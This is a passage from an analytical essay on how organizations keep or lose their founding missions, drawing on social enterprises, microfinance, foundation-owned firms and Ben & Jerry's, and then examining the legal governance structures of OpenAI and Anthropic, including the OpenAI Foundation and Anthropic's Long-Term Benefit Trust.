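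One common technique for this is a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together and treats each group as a theme. It can then estimate how much of the text about a company belongs to each theme. If *p* is a theme's share at one company and *s* its share at another, a simple measure of similarity adds up the smaller of the two shares over all themes:

overlap = Σ min(*p*, *s*)

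Overlap ranges from zero, for two companies with no theme in common, to 100%, for two with identical shares. The figures below are invented to show how the result depends on the comparison.

| Company | Teamwork | Speed | Rules | Overlap with the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 40% | 40% | 20% | – |
| Founder's former employer | 50% | 30% | 20% | 90% |
| Another company in the same industry and city | 20% | 50% | 30% | 80% |
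| A company in a different industry | 10% | 20% | 70% | 50% |

The start-up has a 90% overlap with its founder's former employer, but it also has an 80% overlap with a local competitor where the founder never worked. Most of the resemblance therefore comes from being in the same business in the same place, and at most 10 points are due to the founder. Comparing the 90% only with the 50% for the company in a different industry makes inheritance look stronger than it is.

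Even those 10 points could come from founders having chosen employers that suited them. A researcher could check this by looking at how long each founder had stayed. If the old employer shaped the founder, the extra resemblance should grow with the years spent there. But people who fit in well also tend to stay longer, which could produce the same pattern.

The source of the text also matters, because companies in the same industry often describe their values in the same phrases. Websites and recruitment pages therefore mainly show whether a founder carried over the old employer's language. Employees' accounts are better evidence of how a company treats people.

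## Organizations founded for a social purpose

A purpose that costs money is harder to keep than habits founders bring from a former employer, which they can keep without sacrifice. Social enterprises have been trying to keep such a purpose for decades. Because they sell goods or services to support a social mission, they are the closest comparison for an AI lab with a safety mission. Colleges, lenders to the poor and companies owned by charitable foundations face similar conflicts between purpose and money.

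### French enterprises that hire the unemployed

Some French enterprises hire people who have been out of work for a long time, train them and sell what they produce. The aim is for each worker to move on to an ordinary job. In *Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations*, Battilana, Sengul and colleagues (2015) used a panel of these enterprises from 2003 to 2007 to study "social imprinting", their term for a founding team's early emphasis on the social mission.

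This emphasis had two opposing effects. It improved an enterprise's social performance directly, but it also lowered productivity, and lower productivity made social performance worse. The net result is:

total effect = direct effect + (effect on productivity × productivity's effect on social performance)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the founders' emphasis on the social mission directly raises the share of workers who find a job by 10 percentage points. It also lowers productivity by 8%, and each 1% of lost productivity reduces that share by half a point. The net gain is 10 − 4 = 6 points. But if productivity fell by 25%, the loss would be 12.5 points, and the enterprise would help fewer people than one whose founders had cared less about the mission.

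*Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals* (Battilana, 2018) describes how the conflict arises from day to day. Workers have to divide their hours between social workers, who help them with housing, health and job applications, and the production line, where they gain experience and earn the enterprise its revenue. In some enterprises, the social workers and the production supervisors opposed each other so strongly that they risked paralyzing the organization.

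The enterprises that did well on both counts gave the two jobs to separate groups and required them to meet. In these meetings, which the researchers call "spaces of negotiation", social workers and supervisors discussed each trade-off until they agreed. This evidence comes from a comparison of case studies and is weaker than the panel, but it suggests that a lab could give safety to a separate team without sidelining it, provided the team regularly meets the people who build products and those people can't simply overrule it.

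The panel results also need some caution. *Combining Social Welfare and Market Logics* (Battilana, Pache and colleagues, 2012), an earlier paper by the same researchers, covered the same kind of enterprise over the same years and reached a more positive conclusion. It found that social imprinting and productivity each strengthened the effect of investing in the mission. Both results can be true, but the earlier paper stressed how the two goals help each other, while the later one stressed how they conflict. Founders who cared most about the mission may also have hired the people who were hardest to employ, which would lower productivity even if the founders ran the business well.

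Measuring the mission can also protect it. Battilana describes a technology outsourcing company in Cambodia that counted the disadvantaged people it hired and how many of its staff moved on to other jobs. It also appointed a full-time director to monitor these figures. When the board saw from the figures that the company had missed its social goals, it turned its attention back to them. AI labs would find this harder to copy because they can't count the accidents that didn't happen.

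Even a real sacrifice can be hard to interpret. When the Brazilian microfinance lender Avante had more defaults than it expected, it had to choose between charging its poor customers more and accepting a lower profit. It accepted the lower profit, but its managers expected new mobile technology to restore profits within months, which it did. The choice was still costly, though less so than it would have been for a lender that expected no recovery.

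### Where a commercial side comes from

Some ventures have a commercial side from the start because of who founded them. For example, of two organizations that tackle poor eyesight in developing countries, one gives away adjustable glasses that donors pay for, while the other, VisionSpring, sells glasses through local entrepreneurs, who earn a living from the sales.

In *How the Zebra Got Its Stripes*, Lee and Battilana (2013) asked why some founders create ventures that combine social and commercial aims. They surveyed people who had applied for a fellowship for new social ventures. Each founder rated six statements about the venture's social side and six about its commercial side, and the researchers multiplied the two totals to score how far the venture combined them. Scores were higher if the founder had studied business, worked in a for-profit company or had a parent who had worked in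 one.

The effect of the founder's own business experience rose until about 22 years of experience and then declined. Lee and Battilana had predicted this because they thought people with long business careers become too set in the ways of business to combine it with anything else. But the decline is uncertain, because the survey's respondents averaged 36 years old and few can have spent more than 22 years in business. *How the Zebra Got its Stripes* (Lee and Battilana, 2020), a later version of the study with more than 2,000 ventures, reports that each additional year of experience adds less to the effect. Neither version can rule out that commercially minded people both choose business careers and start commercially oriented ventures.

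A commercial side that founders bring to a venture is as much an imprint as its mission. A venture that later pursues revenue may be following its original design, so an observer has to know that design before calling the pursuit mission drift. The same investor deal would therefore be a larger departure for OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit, than for Anthropic.

### Lenders and colleges under pressure

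Larger samples give a better idea of how common drift is. Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom banks turn away, and critics have long suspected that they move towards richer customers as they become more commercial. Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm tested this in *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), using 11 years of data on lenders in many countries and treating a rise in the average loan as a sign of drift, since poorer people borrow less. The average loan had not risen across the industry, but higher profits and higher costs per customer tended to go with larger loans, so lenders still faced pressure to drift.

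Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz replied in 2011 that a larger average loan need not mean mission drift. Lenders often start a poor customer with a small loan and offer more once it is repaid. They may also lend to richer people to subsidize loans to the poor. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans of $100 and then adds 200 loans of $1,000 to shopkeepers. Its average loan rises from $100 to $250, though no poor customer has lost anything. The share of an AI lab's staff who work on safety is ambiguous in the same way, because it can fall while the number of safety researchers grows.

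Hannan and Freeman gave the move from liberal arts to vocational training as an example of a very hard change, and American liberal arts colleges offer a direct test of it. In *Exploring the Limits of the New Institutionalism* (1996), Matthew Kraatz and Edward Zajac followed more than 600 private liberal arts colleges through the 1970s and into the 1980s, when students increasingly wanted degrees that led to jobs. Many colleges added vocational and professional programs, against their own traditions and the example of the most prestigious colleges. The change didn't hurt enrollment or survival, and it often helped.

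The opposite happened to the Stanford start-ups that changed their blueprint. One reason may be that the colleges mostly added programs and kept the old ones, so the change disrupted less. Students also leave after four years and are replaced by others who were never promised anything different, while a start-up's engineers remember what their employer told them.

The study measured whether the colleges prospered, though, which would be little comfort to a founder who believed in the liberal arts. When customers reward an organization for departing from its founding purpose, as students did here, only people who care about that purpose will defend it.

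### Companies owned by foundations

Some founders have tried to protect a company's purpose by giving the company to a foundation, as Ernst Abbe did at Zeiss. The practice is especially common in Denmark, where foundations control the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Such a foundation has no owners, and its board follows a charter. The board can refuse to sell the company at any price, so it can block the kind of takeover that causes what Hart and Zingales call amoral drift.

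*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and several co-authors, found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark survived longer than others, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. Earlier work had found them about as profitable as companies with ordinary investors. This surprised economists, who had expected a company that nobody owns for profit to be badly run.

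Founders usually hand over a company that is already doing well, which could explain some of its later survival. Longevity is also weak evidence about purpose, because many of the charters make the company's health part of the foundation's task, so the foundation rarely has to choose between its mission and the business.

The foundation's structure also matters. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish companies performed better when the foundation and the company were more formally separate, for instance when different people sat on the two boards. At OpenAI, by contrast, all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, according to Fried and Reiter, two Harvard legal scholars. However, the Danish result concerns economic performance, and directors who sit on both boards might be better informed about safety.

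### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben & Jerry's had a mission that could conflict sharply with its owner's interests. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and kept control after it went public in 1984. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half of their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) gives a detailed history of what followed. Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the article.

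To close its purchase of Ben & Jerry's, Unilever agreed to divide control of the company. Unilever would appoint the chief executive and run finances and operations. An independent board would oversee the social mission, charitable giving and the "essential integrity" of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged to violate that integrity. Nine of the board's 11 seats went to directors who chose their own successors, and two went to Unilever's appointees.

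For two decades, the Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their quarrels private. The board supported ice cream flavors that promoted progressive causes, such as action on climate change. By its own account, it also persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. Ben & Jerry's had to make charitable contributions for only ten years after the sale, but by 2025 it was still giving about $5 million a year to its foundation.

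The arrangement broke down over Israel. Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made the ice cream in Israel under license since the late 1980s and sold it both there and in territory that Israel has occupied since 1967. In about 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales in the occupied territory, and in July 2020 the board told managers to plan a withdrawal from Israeli settlements. But Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the settlements while continuing to sell elsewhere.

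On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence saying the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to this and said so publicly.

At least six US states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued both companies. In June 2022 Unilever settled by handing him ownership of the business in Israel and the occupied territories, including the rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names but not its English one. He could then sell there indefinitely.

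The board of Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever for breaking the terms of the 2000 sale, and the two sides settled in December 2022. Under the settlement, as later amended, Unilever promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or support the farmers who grow them. It also promised $5 million over two years for human rights and humanitarian groups. Unilever then refused to fund groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and an arbitrator upheld the first of these refusals. The board sued again in November 2024.

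In December 2025 Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a retroactive nine-year limit on directors' terms, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026 only the parent company's two appointees were left, and the former directors were asking a court to let them challenge the changes. Magnum planned to appoint a new independent chair, who would then choose new directors.

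Ben & Jerry's social mission therefore had guardians for about 25 years. After that, the mission's wording remained, but control of the mission passed to the owner, at least for a time.

### The argument against mission guardians

People usually worry that mission guardians will do too little by giving way to investors, founders and staff who own shares. Fried and Reiter agree that this is a risk but add that guardians may also do too much.

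Fried and Reiter argue that fully independent guardians are less accountable than ordinary directors, whom investors can dismiss and can reward when profits rise. No outsider can dismiss such a guardian, and a guardian's pay can't be tied to a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Guardians therefore face few consequences for a bad decision. They may take a stand that hurts investors and also sets back the mission as they themselves understand it, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

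Fried and Reiter discuss two companies whose directors acted as guardians of a social purpose. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors' attempt to end sales in the occupied territories led to the seller there gaining a permanent right to continue. At OpenAI, the directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, apparently in part over safety, but soon had to take him back, and most of them lost their seats. Fried and Reiter count Anthropic as the only other company with guardians of this kind. They think its arrangement is safer for investors because a large enough majority of stockholders can remove its trust.

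They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies do society much good, because a rival without guardians will take any profitable opportunity those companies turn down. This objection applies to any voluntary restraint, including that of a founder who needs no guardian. It is weaker where the restrained company sets an example that regulators or competitors later follow.

### How much three companies prove

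Both companies with guardians that investors could not remove had a public crisis, but two cases are weak evidence of how often such crises happen. If 30% of these companies ever had one, the chance that the first two would both have one is 0.3², or 9%. If half did, the chance is 25%. Fried and Reiter write that guardians might remain effective indefinitely at other companies, and at Ben & Jerry's they had been effective for two decades.

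The count also depends on which companies are included. Fried and Reiter leave out Bosch and Patagonia because they have no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk because their controlling entities' missions fit well with investors' interests. The distinction is reasonable, but it excludes most of the long-lived examples. Whether a mission conflicts with profit can also depend on events. Unilever must have considered Ben & Jerry's mission fairly harmless in 2000, or it would not have agreed to the terms.

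It is also unclear how much the dispute cost Unilever's investors. The company's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a very short period around the 2021 announcement, but Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it had also just reported disappointing results. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over several months, during which Unilever also made an unpopular bid for the consumer health business of the drug maker GSK. Gioino puts the states' sales at almost $1 billion, less than 1% of Unilever's value at the time. The dispute certainly did harm, but these figures don't separate it from the effects of other events.

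The directors failed less completely than the phrase "opposite of their mission" suggests. Without their decision, Zinger would probably have kept renewing the license and selling in the same places. Afterwards, Zinger had a permanent right to sell but no longer used the English brand name, and Palestinian farmers had been promised at least $20 million over ten years. The directors partly succeeded if they wanted to end the company's own part in the sales, but if they wanted to stop the sales, they failed and made them harder to stop in future.

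Fried and Reiter also argue that the directors went beyond the company's mission, which they describe as limited to matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to certain ingredients. But the articles of incorporation, which they quote, commit the company to eliminating "injustices in our local, national and international communities". The articles also call the mission nonpartisan, so each side could find support in them. A mission this broad gives whoever interprets it a lot of discretion, and "humanity's benefit" is an even broader mission.

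### Who defeated the mission

Fried and Reiter blame the guardians' lack of accountability, but the events at Ben & Jerry's can be explained at least as well by the guardians having too little power. They could object to a license, but Unilever chose the chief executive, managed the money and settled the lawsuit with Zinger. It remains uncertain whether Unilever had the right to hand over the business against the board's wishes, because the 2022 settlement ended the case before a court ruled on it. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest in a footnote that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

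The events of December 2025 also weaken the claim that nobody could remove these directors. Magnum changed the bylaws, and within weeks the directors were gone. Fried and Reiter reply that a court may still find the change unlawful, and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. Their reply fairly describes how Unilever behaved, but if the change stands, the directors' independence had depended on the owner's willingness to respect it.

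The two explanations call for opposite remedies. If guardians fail because they answer to nobody, investors should be able to dismiss them. If they fail because the owner can bypass them, they need more control over executives, money and assets, and letting investors dismiss them would make the problem worse. The Ben & Jerry's case alone can't show which explanation is right, since its guardians were both unaccountable and weak.

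OpenAI's directors had far more legal power in 2023, including full control of the business. They still had to reverse their decision after about 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, because no charter could have made those employees stay. As resource dependence theory would predict, guardians with every legal right may still lose if people the company can't replace oppose them.

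## Founding documents and legal control at OpenAI and Anthropic

The staff revolt of 2023 showed that OpenAI's legal documents could not guarantee who ran the company. The documents still determine what directors owe to the mission, who can replace them and who can sue them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten these terms since their founding, though some of the edits that drew the most attention did not change any duty.

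### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

American charities describe their mission every year on Form 990, a public tax return. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the wording on the nine forms OpenAI's nonprofit completed for 2016 to 2024.

| Years covered | What changed from the version before |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | (first version) |
| 2018–2019 | OpenAI no longer wants to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
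| 2020 | Small changes of phrasing |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy" safe AI, where it had wanted to "help the world build" it |
| 2022–2023 | The AI it builds is now to be one that "safely" benefits humanity |
| 2024 | One short sentence, without "safely", "safe" or "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |

The article's title overstates the number of changes, since six versions make only five. Gioino also writes that every filing before the last included the word "safely", but it first appeared in the 2022 version. The earlier filings all mentioned "safe AI technology", so the filing for 2024, released in November 2025, was the first with no reference to safety.

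OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and sold stakes in it to investors, but its tax filings through 2023 still described it as unconstrained by a need for financial return. Anyone who judged the company by these filings would have thought its founding purpose was still intact four years after its finances had changed.

The edits to the mission on the tax form probably changed no legal duty, because that text is only a description. A nonprofit's legal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes OpenAI's certificate, which committed the nonprofit to technology that would "benefit the public" and said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The passage doesn't mention safety either, and the words "when applicable" let the directors decide what to share.

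Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed that "safely" had gone, argues that the change still matters. If neither the OpenAI Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety, he says, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it. OpenAI replied that its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". The Foundation now gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", a phrase OpenAI had been using since 2018.

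### The promise to help a rival

The formula comes from the Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018, a year before it took investors' money. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is OpenAI's term for AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss quotes another line from the Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", as evidence of the purpose of the company's structure.

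OpenAI's Charter addresses the danger of a race with an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

OpenAI could lose nearly everything it has by keeping this promise, so keeping it would be about as clear a sacrifice as a company can make. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building AGI. A lab that considers itself the most responsible developer will seldom decide that a rival meets the condition. OpenAI issued a further set of principles in April 2026. Like the Charter, these principles commit the company only as far as it is willing to be held to them, unless a contract or certificate of incorporation gives them legal force.

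### Anthropic's stated public benefit

Anthropic has left fewer public records of its mission because it isn't a charity and doesn't have to describe its mission to the tax authorities every year. Willison compared the certificates it had filed in Delaware. The first referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", while every later version up to 2024 referred instead to humanity's "long term benefit". The 2026 share filing still uses the later wording.

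This is only one edit, but it changed a legal text. Directors must weigh the benefit that the certificate names, so new wording changes what they must consider. The practical effect is likely to be small, because the commitment to develop AI "responsibly" stayed. A longer horizon could equally help directors justify giving up sales today to avoid a distant danger or racing today for a distant benefit.

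Neither version contains the word "safe". Ebrahim's complaint about OpenAI therefore applies to Anthropic too, unless "responsibly" covers the same ground.

The duty is also hard to enforce. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains, people harmed by a public benefit corporation have no right to sue over how its directors balanced competing interests. Shareholders can sue, but judges rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A director who gave the public benefit very little weight would therefore be unlikely to be held liable.

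### How OpenAI changed its legal form

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duties to the charity's purposes. Usually only the directors or a state attorney general can sue to enforce such duties.

Donations did not cover the cost of the research. In 2019 OpenAI created for-profit subsidiaries, sold stakes in them, moved the nonprofit's employees into them, and gave those employees stakes too. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Investors accepted a cap on their profits of up to 100 times their investment. One subsidiary's partnership agreement required it to put the charity's purposes ahead of maximizing profits, and OpenAI advised investors on its website to think of their money as given "in the spirit of a donation". The profits from AGI were to go to the nonprofit and the rest of humanity.

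Investors grew less willing to accept these terms. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more ordinary company with no cap on profits, according to Gioino. This is a very direct form of resource dependence, in which investors made their funding conditional on a new legal structure. OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In April 2025 a group that included AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it.

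The October 2025 settlement gave each side part of what it wanted. Investors got ordinary shares without caps, and Microsoft received 27%, slightly more than the Foundation. The owners of the 74% outside the Foundation appoint no directors, so Gioino's description of the nonprofit as giving up 74% of its control confuses ownership with control.

The bigger legal change was to directors' duties. OpenAI's 2019 agreement put the mission ahead of profit, while directors of a public benefit corporation only have to balance the two. On its face, this is the largest weakening of a founding obligation at either company, though the attorneys general limited it with conditions.

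### The attorneys general's conditions

California's agreement with OpenAI confirms the Foundation's power over the company's board and gives authority to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

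A further condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety or security. This restores the mission's old priority for those decisions, though someone still has to classify a decision as one about safety. Another condition gave the Foundation a year to ensure that at least two of its directors did not also sit on the company's board.

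For most of that year only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, met this description. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano used to work at OpenAI and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees, so he has now held a role meant to protect the mission at both labs.

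The remaining overlap between the boards is a weakness. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did, but that directors who sit on both boards will find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation's shares add to the difficulty because they fund its work on curing diseases and other causes, so a director who halts a profitable model also shrinks the charity's budget.

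The committee also has to choose to use its power, which is to override decisions. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a group of staff assesses each model's risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee's part-time directors must learn of a problem early enough, and understand it well enough, to override that decision.

Even so, the Foundation's control is probably the clearest imprint at either lab. The founders chose the nonprofit form when they expected donations to fund the lab. Ten years later the company needed tens of billions of dollars and tried to shed much of that form. Fried and Reiter argue that it failed because of its origins, since the two states still regulate it as a charity. The Foundation's control thus lasted after it had become a burden, which is the hardest part of the definition of an imprint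 to meet. It lasted because public officials insisted on it, whereas at Zeiss the employees had defended their founder's rules.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who helped fund the nonprofit and now owns a competing AI company, sued Sam Altman and OpenAI in 2024. He accused them of betraying the nonprofit's founding mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology.

In May 2026 the jury ruled against Musk because he had waited too long to sue. The verdict left open whether the founders had made a binding promise in 2015 and, if so, whether OpenAI broke it. It protects OpenAI from this claim but is not evidence that the company kept to its mission. The attorneys general obtained far more from OpenAI without going to trial than Musk did as a donor suing the company.

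### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, and it added an oversight trust in 2023. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as an attempt to "fine-tune" the company's governance to the challenges of transformative AI. Anthropic reasoned that directors elected by shareholders will favor shareholders, so people with no financial stake should choose most of the board.

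The trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. It holds a single share of a special class, Class T, which lets it appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The board oversees the chief executive. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the share filing described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but they can intervene only through the directors they choose.

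The trust has been slow to use this power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicted, based on the terms of Anthropic's certificate, that the trust would control the board by 2025 at the latest. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists only three trust appointees on the board in early October 2026: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The board had three other directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie.

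Narasimhan had joined only in April. If this account of the board is complete, the trust's appointees had formed an actual majority for just a few weeks before the October share filing. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier analysis, had already criticized the trust for not replacing two departed trustees or filling an empty board seat. The trust gives up control when it leaves seats empty, even if nobody has tried to take that control away.

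The trustees have also changed. Anthropic's board picked the first five, most of whom had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Only one of them was still a trustee in October 2026: the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. The other trustees by then were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was vacant.

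These trustees are experienced and independent, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety, the first kind of expertise the share filing says trustees should have. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The trust can keep its charter and powers while its members' understanding of its purpose gradually shifts, as the worked example of dilution would suggest for any group that keeps replacing its members.

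### The founders' 50.1%

Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its share filing on June 1, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It then asked shareholders to approve a new class of stock for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic published the filing on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios expected OpenAI to publish its own filing by the time Anthropic set a price. OpenAI still appears to be privately held, since its third-quarter revenue became known only through a person familiar with what it had told investors.

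The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, held by a company the seven of them own. It carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to stockholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't appoint. Public investors split the other 49.9%. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without diluting the founders' 50.1%.

This vote depends little on how much of Anthropic the founders own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. Together, then, the seven own about a tenth of it. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and still 50.1% of the vote.

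Two rules limit the founders' control. If most of them can't agree on how to use the share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's, so investors decide. The share also disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups that stand for election in different years, which makes it slower for a hostile buyer to replace directors.

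Anthropic justifies the arrangement by describing its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of these seven people, but the arrangement protects their judgment, and it protects the mission only as long as their judgment serves it. In 2021 the company had founders and a stated benefit. The trust came two years later, and the founders' guaranteed majority is new, added with the listing. Most of Anthropic's present system of control was therefore added after its founding, though the founders are still at its center.

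### Whether investors can still end the trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the company's legal advisers wrote. The advisers called this "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders if the trustees behaved badly. The required majority would rise over time, as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

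Critics doubted that such a trust could stand up to investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cited the override as a reason it might not. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the threshold for using it was high enough to matter. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter called the override a "kill switch", and Gioino covered their argument in June under a headline about a safety mission that "Wall Street can veto".

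The October filing seems to have made that description out of date. Public investors have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they can't reach any majority unless the founders agree. With a hypothetical threshold of 75% of all votes, the founders would need about half of the public's votes to reach it. The filing warns buyers of the ordinary shares that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of a stockholder vote.

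If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, they now hold the kill switch. The employees' special shares, Class E, have no financial value and vote only on limited matters. Investors could have a separate right under the trust agreement, though loops found nothing in the pre-listing certificate that let shareholders override the trust. The trust's special share could be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent.

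This is better for the safety mission than a veto for Wall Street, as long as the founders and staff care more about safety than investors do. But the trust can't reliably restrain the founders, the people it is most likely to need to restrain, because they make up half of the group that can overrule it. When the founders leave, their share will lapse, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on.

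| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mission guardians | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Directors they appoint | All | Four of seven |
| Who chooses new guardians | The Foundation's board | The trustees |
| Who can overrule them | No vote of shareholders | Probably the founders and employees together |
| Power to halt a model's release | Explicit, through the safety committee | None directly |
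| Financial interest | The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company | Trustees own no stock |
| Who can enforce their duties | The attorneys general | The company and large, long-standing stockholders |

OpenAI's guardians are now stronger on paper than Anthropic's, even though OpenAI tried to weaken them and Anthropic created its own voluntarily. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule at Anthropic giving the board the final say on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model.

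Who can hold the guardians to their duties, shown in the last row of the table, matters as much as the power to halt a release. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue a trustee for neglecting them. Anthropic's trust has a purpose but no beneficiaries, so its agreement gives the right to sue to the company and certain stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let the company take profitable risks. OpenAI's guardians answer to attorneys general, who own no shares in the company but have many other charities to watch and may lose interest.

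### Employees and suppliers with a stake

Both structures were designed mainly to restrain shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues mainly that at an AI start-up the stronger pressure comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers paid partly in shares. An ordinary shareholder who disagrees with the board can sell, but an engineer or a cloud provider can cripple the company by leaving.

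OpenAI had both kinds when its board dismissed Altman. In early 2024 employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. (This is a rise of about 176%, not the nearly 300% given in the chapter.) Microsoft owned a stake and ran the servers, and Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without those servers.

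The chapter calls its account of how these groups reversed the dismissal speculative, and staff may have wanted Altman back for reasons other than money. Its general point still fits the newer arrangements uncomfortably well. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic, but they still have leverage as suppliers of computing power. Anthropic employees' special shares may even give them a formal right to the kind of influence that OpenAI's staff used informally. But employees could also use the votes those shares carry to defend the trust, so the effect depends on what they believe and how much of their wealth is in the company.

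One remedy would tie pay to safety. A company might promise an employee 1,000 shares after three years, rising to 1,500 if it met its safety goals and falling to 500 if it had serious accidents. But the company would have to measure safety fairly, and some dangers would appear only after it had paid out the shares. Another remedy is a cheap loan that turns into stock if the founders abandon the mission, diluting everyone else's holdings. The lender accepts a low return in exchange for protecting the mission, but according to the chapter, there are probably too few such lenders to finance an AI lab.

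Listing on the stock market also brings back the scattered shareholders Hart and Zingales had in mind when they described amoral drift. At Anthropic, though, a bidder who bought every public share would still have less than half of the votes. The founders have blocked this kind of takeover for as long as their share lasts, using one of the defenses Hart and Zingales recommended.

### Weiss's doubts about "aligned" companies

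Weiss calls such structures "aligned structuring" and is skeptical of them altogether. Weiss examines their control rights, limits on profit and special legal forms in turn.

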